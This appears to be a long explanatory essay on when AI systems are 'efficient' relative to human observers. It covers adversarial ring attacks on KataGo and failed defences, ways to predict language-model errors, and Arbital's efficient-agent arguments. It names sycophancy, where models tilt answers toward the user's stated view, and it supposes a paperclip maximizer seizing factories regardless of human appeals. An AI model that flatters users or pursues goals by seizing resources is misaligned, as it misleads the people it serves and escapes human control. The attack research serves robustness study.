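Training the attacker took about as much computing as one V100, a graphics chip used for AI, does in 2,200 days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate lowered it to 10%. The attacker trained on about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

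By the Elo formula, a player who scores 97.3% against KataGo should be rated about 620 points above it. But in more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the attacker earned a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A single rating for each player can't account for these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the attacker.

### The circular group

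The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the attack works. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and takes away its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the ring, when it is too late to save it.

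Wu suggested an explanation based on KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network could count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own liberties to the total from its neighbour and pass the result on. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen.

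Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but left the rest of the fight unchanged. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right, including his claim that rings were too rare in the training games for the network to learn a better way of counting.

More search corrects some of KataGo's errors, but not all. A Go expert on the team picked ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten using 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it preferred a winning move in eight. However, an attacker trained against more search set its traps further ahead. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move every time.

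Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but one of the researchers pointed out on LessWrong that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the top 250 in the world.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

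### Three attempts to repair the program

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had been using one of them since December 2022, starting a small fraction of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions with rings on the board. Later versions of KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers.

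For another defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they trained the program to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved program. For the last defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. New attackers beat all three:

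| Program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
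| Same | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then can't take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

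The developers added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the gift attack's success rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 chip-days, until it could beat the May 2024 version with a larger ring. This extra training used 0.7% as much computing as the developers had used on KataGo. The table's figure of 9% includes all of the attacker's earlier training.

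In the nine-round experiment, the defences took 282 chip-days in total and the attacks took 5,114. After each defence, the program usually beat all the earlier attackers if it searched at least a little. But small changes to the ring or the stones inside it, which a human would hardly notice, were enough to beat the program again. The separately trained attacker in the table had never played against the intermediate versions of the program. It won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make some attacks harder.

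The proof that a forecaster's corrections must eventually end assumes a fixed population of cases. It doesn't directly apply to Go, because each new attacker changes which positions arise. A program can still badly misjudge the next attacker's positions after becoming very accurate on those of the last.

The vision transformer played at about the level of the strongest humans when it used 65,536 visits. It still lost to a ring attack, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that trains only against itself is under little pressure to explore such positions. The 467% figure looks high because they trained this program only briefly and because it includes all the compute used for the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took 409 chip-days, while training the vision transformer took 563.

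### Human robustness and instrumental efficiency

Tseng and colleagues also define a "human-robust" program, using an imagined all-knowing observer who watches the program and may sometimes ask a person of ordinary skill to decide in the program's place. The program is human-robust in an environment if the observer can find no moments at which the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In Go, the environment is a set of opponents, and a substantially better result means winning a game that the program would have lost.

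None of the defended programs is human-robust against the new attackers. An amateur who took over from the program at the right moment could capture the small group inside the ring, or keep the two stones that KataGo gives away.

Human robustness is stricter than instrumental efficiency, because the person doesn't have to know when to step in. The club player is right in five of 200 disagreements with a chess engine but doesn't know which five. If the player has good reasons for those five moves, the all-knowing observer can ask for exactly those, so the engine isn't human-robust. It may still be efficient relative to the player.

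KataGo isn't instrumentally efficient against the ring attacker either. A beginner can play the whole game themselves, so they don't need to know when to step in. One of the researchers, a beginner, beat the attacker this way, while KataGo with 4,096 visits won less than 3% of its games against it. So if the domain includes games against this attacker, a beginner can identify playing the game themselves as a better strategy than KataGo's.

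### What the attack refutes

The attack shows that KataGo is not efficient relative to human players in every legal position. This was true even before anyone found the attack. An amateur who saw a ring in danger could have told KataGo to defend it, but such positions were so rare that almost nobody had the chance until the attacker found them.

The claim still holds for ordinary games. An amateur who overruled KataGo whenever they disagreed would lose far more than they gained, because almost none of their disagreements would involve rings.

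Whether people could name a strategy that beats KataGo depended on the date and their tools. Before late 2022, nobody seems to have known a reliable one. Wang and colleagues were sure that KataGo had weaknesses, since nobody can play Go perfectly, but they needed a copy of the program and thousands of chip-days of computation to find a strategy that exploited them. Once they had published the games, a strong amateur could learn it without either. The version of KataGo they attacked hadn't changed, but it was no longer efficient relative to strong amateurs, because they now knew how to beat it.

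The same discovery lets people predict some of the errors in KataGo's estimates. If the 2022 version estimates a 99% chance of winning while an opponent closes in on its ring, someone who knows about the attack can predict that the estimate is too high. Before the discovery, they would have had good reason to trust the program's estimate over their own.

Such knowledge can also go out of date, as a published pattern in share prices does once traders learn of it. Pelrine tried to copy the newer attacks by hand against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The gift attack worked only when KataGo didn't search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. The new ring attack took more than 20 attempts to succeed at 512 visits, but the larger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. A claim that a program is efficient relative to strong amateurs therefore has to specify the program's version and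 which attacks the amateurs have studied.

### Should anyone call these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post's author argued from Pelrine's wins that the strongest Go programs aren't superhuman, since strong human players can beat them. A commenter called this misleading because the players were using a strategy that a computer had found after extensive training against KataGo.

The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers. If someone studied Magnus Carlsen's games with an engine, found a flaw in one of his favourite openings and beat him with it, people would say the player had won. The commenter answered that the case would be much less clear if the player had questioned a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

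They agree about what happened but disagree about which comparison "superhuman" should refer to. KataGo is clearly superhuman if judged by its average results against people who haven't studied the attack. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest players, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. The versions that researchers attacked are not superhuman if the standard is their worst results against any opponent, because they lose to an opponent that beginners can beat.

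Nobody has tested human champions in the same way. Researchers can't play a million games against a fixed copy of a champion, and a champion who lost a large ring once would probably watch for rings in the next game. So although the attacks show that KataGo makes an error that people avoid, they don't show that a fixed copy of a human champion would be harder to exploit. Someone who relies on a program usually needs to know how it will do against the opponents it will face, and whether any of them can practise against a copy.

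### Newer versions and other games

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger versions with larger networks, which the researchers didn't test. No later public test seems to settle whether the current KataGo is still vulnerable. The record of earlier repairs gives reason to expect that a new attacker could succeed, but we can't infer from it how much computing power the attacker would need.

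Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, but the same approach has worked in at least one very different game, Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players can't see each other's cards. ByteRL, the champion program, chooses its moves without search. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat it about 90% of the time, and Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, got the same result. Both sides had the same cards and took turns going first, so no attacker could have won more than about half the games against a program without weaknesses.

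Rubin then trained attackers against a new program that does search. On each turn, it samples possible hands and decks for the opponent and picks the plan that does best on average. The attackers won far less often against it:

| Program | Trained attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% |
| New program, 16 samples | 61.9% |
| New program, 64 samples | 69.3% |

With 64 samples, the new program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL when it treated every available card as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, and 56.6% when it guessed the deck from another strong program's choices. The two programs are therefore close in strength, and their results against each other don't show how much easier ByteRL is to exploit. The comparison is inexact because in the attack tests Rubin told the new program which cards were in the opponent's deck.

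All of these attacks require training a new opponent for each program, which takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute by searching directly for situations in which a program plays badly. It needs no training and works with any type of program. The search for contradictions in Leela's chess evaluations also looked for positions the program misjudged without training an opponent. Neither method has to find a way to reach those positions in a real game, whereas the ring attack was useful to a human player because it included one.

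## Predicting where current language models fail

A Go player who has studied the ring attack can predict where an older version of KataGo will go wrong. To predict a language model's failures, users would need similar knowledge about a far wider range of tasks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe the leading models as "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

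Predicting how often a model will fail at a kind of task is different from predicting which questions it will get wrong, and both are different from predicting the direction of its errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 history questions, gets 900 right and says it is 90% sure of each answer. A person who knows only the failure rate expects 100 wrong answers but can't correct them without knowing which they are, and can't improve on the model's stated confidence, which already matches that rate. If the model instead says it is 99% sure of each answer, the same person can tell that its confidence is nine percentage points too high on average.

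Someone who can predict which of a model's answers are wrong knows which ones to check, but may not have better answers. If a yes-or-no answer is probably wrong, the other answer is probably right, but knowing that a proof is probably wrong may not help anyone find a correct one. So when a model claims to be sure, a predictable failure always counts against that claim, but it counts against the answer itself only if the observer has a better one.

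### What people infer from one answer

People often judge a model by a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how they make these judgments. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks that covered school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

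Most random pairs of questions produced no revision, so the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that would. BERT predicted whether people would change their minds with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

People therefore generalize in regular ways, but that doesn't make them right. To check, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's beliefs about many more questions and compared these beliefs with the answers of eight models. Let $y$ be 1 if an answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b$ the believed chance that it would be right, and $\alpha$ the weight on wrong answers. The score is

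$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,y+\alpha(1-y)\,]}$$

A user with weight $\alpha$ relies on the model when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For users who need only a 50% chance of a right answer, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who need a 99% chance, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

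The change in ranking is weak evidence, because the gap is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. But the scores themselves are informative. At the 99% threshold $\alpha$ is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. On average, people gave wrong answers just over a 60% chance of being right, whether the answers came from GPT-4 or Alpaca.

One reason for such mistakes is that people expect a model to struggle with whatever people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was uncorrelated with how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted its results assumed that problems harder for people would be harder for ChatGPT too. When the share of people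 who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 3.2 points. Participants who predicted a random person's results lowered their estimate by 6.5 points.

Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up assigning it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. When it appeared as a neutral "black box", only 15% ended up assigning it every problem, and 73% found the best policy.

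People may also react too little to a failure rate they have just seen. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five contained errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Anyone who expected the same success rate as in the examples should have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, a drop of six cents instead of 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which could explain part of the difference.

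In this experiment, errors on simple diagrams didn't reduce the bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. Dreyfuss and Raux had found that failures on easy problems lowered people's expectations more than failures on hard ones. Participants in this experiment saw their examples in order of difficulty, so the pattern may have been easy to notice.

### Is an easy question a safe question?

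Even if a language model fails more often on questions that people find hard, there may be no level of difficulty below which users can trust its answers without checking. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., Nature, 2024) reported this for the model families it studied. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger and more heavily trained ones still got some of those wrong. These models also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had often avoided the question.

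Suppose a model fails on 40% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. Difficulty then predicts its failure rate well. But a user who asks 50 easy questions a day still gets about one wrong answer and can't tell which it is.

The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they chose the examples, the collection doesn't show how often these models fail. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives another case, a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

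Recent studies mostly find that a question's difficulty for people helps predict whether models will fail on it, unlike the mathematics experiment with GPT-3.5. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles for which all three judgements were wrong and 47% of those for which all three were right.

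But a person's own failure is a poor reason to expect a strong model to fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had missed. Inspecting the puzzles revealed no single reason for its success.

In their own subjects, experts can better predict where models fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and experts rated the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. The models did better on questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible, and the experts' ratings were a much more reliable guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. These ratings predict failure rates, so a model may still get a particular question right even if experts rated it as difficult or less feasible.

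Models can also fail when a single word in a problem changes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on pairs of short problems about cause and effect that differed in one word, which changed the correct answer. In one problem, the correct answer was that a soup became colder, but both people and models tended to miss this. The errors were very consistent across models. An observer who doesn't make the same mistake could therefore use people's typical mistakes to predict when a model will err and which wrong answer it will give. However, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the effects of other small changes, in phrasing or formatting, as hard to predict.

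### Teaching people where a model fails

If a model's errors fall into patterns, users could learn those patterns. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) use two measures in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. Error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. They required an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means that at least a third of the answers that fit the pattern are wrong.

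On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills with an error ratio that high, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Its other errors were in skills where it usually succeeded. As a model improves, a list of its weak skills can become shorter and less useful for predicting its errors, because the list covers a smaller share of them.

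The researchers also tested whether teaching 20 participants about GPT-3.5 helped them predict its failures. Participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each whether they would use the AI. They then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted its failures better the second time. The experiment had no comparison group without teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

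The effect of teaching varied greatly by subject. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, where participants seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit. An earlier study with the same questions found that teaching did not help people and the AI answer more questions correctly together. Stringham and colleagues point out that people who know the AI will probably fail may still use its answer because they can't answer the question themselves.

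### Statistical predictors

A program called an "assessor" can look for the patterns instead. Before a model answers a question, the assessor estimates the chance that the answer will be correct. To train an assessor, researchers run the model on thousands of questions, record which it gets right, and use a statistical method to predict success from features of the question.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained 12 kinds of assessor for each of 41 language models, to predict from numerical summaries of a question's text whether the model would answer it correctly. Most assessors performed little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The researchers also measured what share of questions a user could give a model while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. The best combinations of model and assessor did well with a 20% limit, but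 the share dropped sharply at 10% and was almost zero for limits stricter than 5%.

Better features improved the predictions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for describing what each question requires. A language model follows written rules to score the question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. Scores range from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above".

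Each tested model gets an ability score on the same scales, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. The actual assessor combines all 18 demands, plus a score for how hard the answer is to guess, in a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). It learned from 16,108 questions and had these AUROC values:

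| Model | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weighted average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The assessor was least reliable when a strong model faced an unfamiliar kind of question, which is where users need it most. One reason is that the data contained few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate for that model.

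Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, made a game in which people guess whether GPT-4 will succeed at a task, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report that players barely beat random guessing. This doesn't show that programs predict failures better than people do, because the people and the programs judged different questions. Successes and failures are easier to tell apart in a set that mixes very easy and very hard questions than in one where most questions are of middling difficulty. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same questions and the same record of the model's earlier answers.

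### Does an assessor belong to the observer class?

Errors predicted by an assessor, a tool that estimates where a model will fail, count against the model's efficiency if the claim of efficiency allows observers to use one. A grandmaster with a stronger chess engine is likewise a different observer from a grandmaster alone. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. An assessor flags 200 of the questions, and the model gets only 100 of these right, compared with 700 of the other 800. Its confidence was 30 points too high on the flagged questions and 7.5 points too low on the rest. The model is efficient relative to a person who knows only its overall record, but not relative to one who has the assessor.

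The assessor has side information because it learned from a record of the model's successes and failures that the model may never have seen. If giving the model the same record removes the assessor's advantage, the model was only missing data about itself.

To improve the answers as well, the observer needs another person or system to answer the flagged questions. In the example, a second model that answered 70% of them correctly would raise the number of correct answers from 800 to 840. If the second model did no better than the first on these questions, the observer could improve only the stated confidence.

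### Tests that people built because they expected failure

Some researchers deliberately look for predictable failures. The ARC-AGI tests, published by the nonprofit ARC Prize, contain puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Each test is in effect a public prediction that current models will fail on a certain kind of puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize excluded or revised games that were too difficult, and at least two people beat each game it kept, though not everyone could.

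When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in "ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly the record then rose:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the rise came from a change in how the models played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one uses memory features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores as 62.7%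 on the standard setup and up to 99.9% on the adapted one. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

So a prediction about what a model will fail at has to specify the setup. A prediction in November that GPT-6.2 would fall well short of a perfect score was right for the standard setup but wrong for the adapted one. The setup can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the score rose from under 1% to over 60% in about half a year even with the standard setup.

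ARC Prize had also predicted that even when an AI solved a game, it might need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. People who knew these games and the earlier models very well were wrong about where the next models would be weak.

### How long a published failure lasts

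The failure on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared from the best models faster than most weaknesses described so far. Patterns in share prices kept more than two fifths of their average return after publication, and researchers were still finding new ring attacks on KataGo more than a year after its developers started training against them. A public score gives every developer the same clear target, which probably helps them fix the failure faster.

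Fixing a failure sometimes requires no training. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 won every level of the public games. A weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.4 by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows how fast a known failure can disappear once somebody writes down what to do, though it doesn't show that the weaker model could work out new games alone.

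Some models still did poorly, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. A prediction that a particular small model can't play these games could therefore still be correct two months after the same prediction about AI in general went out of date in September.

A high score on one test also doesn't show that people can't find failures elsewhere. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI-2 would have seen almost nothing left to correct. ARC Prize warns that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. But until somebody builds the next test, expecting models to fail it doesn't identify a specific error. It is like being sure that a chess engine will make a bad move somewhere in its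 next thousand without knowing which one.

### Overconfidence

Some biases don't depend on the subject. If a model's stated confidence is usually too high, an observer can predict the direction of that error without knowing chemistry or law. Overconfidence doesn't necessarily make the answers worse, just as adding half a pawn to every evaluation doesn't change a chess engine's moves. It matters when a user relies on the stated confidence to decide what to check.

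The largest published gaps between confidence and accuracy come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. *The Impossible Backhand*, a 2026 blog essay by Dubach, reports calibration errors of 34% to 89% for AI models on this exam. With an error of 34%, a model that gives its answers 90% confidence might be right 56% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use, because the exam's organisers selected questions that leading models had answered wrongly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and a test designer keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong. On that test, the model is still 80% sure of each answer, but its accuracy is zero. The organisers didn't use later models to select questions, but those models share many weaknesses with earlier ones, so some of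 the effect remains.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. Researchers give a model a person's sex and the minimum age they reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that the true age is within a given number of years of that estimate. Researchers can calculate the correct probability from mortality statistics. If it is 40% and the model gives 70%, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Narrowing the range makes the task harder, so researchers can also check whether overconfidence grows with difficulty.

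Another way to measure what a model knows about its own limits is to ask it which questions are hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models predicted poorly what students find difficult, and that larger models weren't reliably better. According to The Decoder's report on the study, difficulty ratings were barely better than chance at predicting the models' own errors, even for GPT-5. A model that rates difficulty badly could still report a sensible confidence in each answer, because a difficulty rating isn't a stated probability.

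An observer who knows nothing about the subject can use a record of the model's past answers to reduce its overconfidence by calibeating, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

### Agreement with the user

Language models also tend to shift their answers towards views the user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. An observer who has read the user's message can predict which way the answer is likely to be wrong. If an author says they are proud of a story and asks for a mark out of ten, the observer expects the mark to be too high.

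A tester can measure this by asking the same question twice and changing only the user's opinion. Suppose a model gives a business plan a 70% chance of success when the user likes it and 50% when the user doesn't. The opinion contains no information about the plan, so at least one answer is wrong, and the 20-point difference measures the effect. The tester doesn't have to know the right answer, as with the contradictions in Leela's evaluations.

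The average of the two answers, 60%, removes the bias if liking and disliking the plan move the model equally far in opposite directions. A tester can check this by asking a third time without stating an opinion. The opinions used in the test must be uninformative, because a model that moves towards the view of a doctor who has examined the patient may be using evidence correctly.

The size of this bias differs between models and can change with each new version, so old measurements are unreliable for correcting a new model. But anyone can repeat the test in a few minutes, which makes it one of the quickest ways to check a claim of efficiency.

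### Where current models are efficient

For exam-style questions with definite answers, the best models are probably efficient relative to ordinary users who have no other tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 the leading systems passed documented expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions. Users will sometimes be right when such a model is wrong, but the experiments on human prediction, though mostly done with older models, give little reason to think users could tell when.

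Scoring above an expert baseline doesn't show that a model is efficient relative to the experts, and neither does matching the best forecasters. Researchers would need an encompassing test that uses the experts' own answers to the same questions to establish that.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 with the adapted setup is probably efficient relative to ordinary players, within a small margin for levels where some people need fewer actions. With the standard setup, its efficiency is doubtful. The small models that score a few per cent are clearly not efficient relative to people who can solve the games.

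The models in *SciPredict* were not efficient relative to experts in judging how far to trust their own predictions of the results of scientific experiments. Judging from the 2026 tournaments, professional forecasters could probably still improve the bots' estimates for real-world events.

Ordinary users have the best chance of correcting a model on its stated confidence, because they need only a record of its past answers. If the model is reliably overconfident in that record, its stated confidence is not efficient relative to users or experts, even if none of them could have improved any of the answers.

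## Assuming an agent finds every strategy that people can find

People often predict what a capable agent will do by imagining a plan and assuming the agent will follow it. Anyone who believes the agent is instrumentally efficient can quickly check such a prediction by looking for a better plan. If plan Y seems to serve the agent's goal better than the predicted plan X, then either the agent won't do X, or Y has a hidden flaw, or X has a hidden merit.

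In many films, a machine loses because it doesn't understand that a human might sacrifice themselves for others. A reader's comment on Arbital mentions this as a mistake that an efficient agent wouldn't make. The audience can see that the machine should guard against a sacrifice, so an efficient machine would do so unless guarding has more drawbacks than the audience realises or leaving the gap open has some benefit.

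When someone predicts that the agent will do X, Yudkowsky recommends replying that it wouldn't, because Y would work better. The possibility that Y has a hidden flaw or X a hidden merit matters mainly if the agent does X anyway. If people could appeal to that possibility beforehand, they could defend any prediction by supposing that a bad plan has advantages nobody knows about.

The argument predicts that the agent should do at least as well on average, by its own goal, as it would by using Y, but not that it will use Y.

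### A time machine instead of a mind

Arbital suggests picturing an efficient paperclip maximizer as a time machine connected to an output channel. The machine has no thoughts or intentions. For every possible output, it looks into the future and counts the paperclips that would result, then produces the output that leads to the most.

The picture of a time machine is meant to stop people from treating the agent as a person. Someone who imagines a mind may also imagine persuading it to trade with humans, because humans are productive and could help it make paperclips. With a time machine, the only question is which future contains more paperclips. If trade leads to a billion paperclips and seizing the factories leads to a trillion, the machine seizes the factories regardless of any argument for trade.

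Arbital warns against using the time machine picture to judge what an agent can do. The time machine could immediately open a lock that needs a 4096-bit key, because it can see which of about $10^{1233}$ possible keys works. No physical agent could search through that many. The time machine beats every possible strategy, while an efficient agent only has to match the strategies that its observers can name.

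The picture also exaggerates how useless it is to argue with an agent. A real agent can't see the future, so it may lack a fact that a person has. If the factories will stop working without their staff and the agent doesn't know this, telling it could change its plan. The argument would work because it gives the agent information about paperclips, but an appeal to fairness would still have no effect.

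### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as intelligent as the character to know exactly what the character would do.

Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't foresee all its moves, but they knew it would try to win and expected it to be good at winning. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve.

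Arbital illustrates the idea with an imitator called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The observer is exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects Deep Blue to win far more often.

This is possible because the observer can't calculate everything that follows from a position. If Deep Blue chooses a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something good about that move, whereas RandomBlue would choose the same move only by chance. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out Deep Blue's move in advance and give it a probability of 100%, so RandomBlue would always make the same move.

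Calibration doesn't capture this difference. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer gives each one 5%, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but contain no information about which move is best, even though the observer can still be almost certain who will win.

In very simple games, Vingean uncertainty disappears. Adults who know how to play noughts and crosses can't lose to a more intelligent opponent, because they already know the best replies.

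### When a surprising move is a mistake

If the agent does something that looks wrong, another possible explanation is that it isn't efficient and has made an error. An observer can calculate how likely this is.

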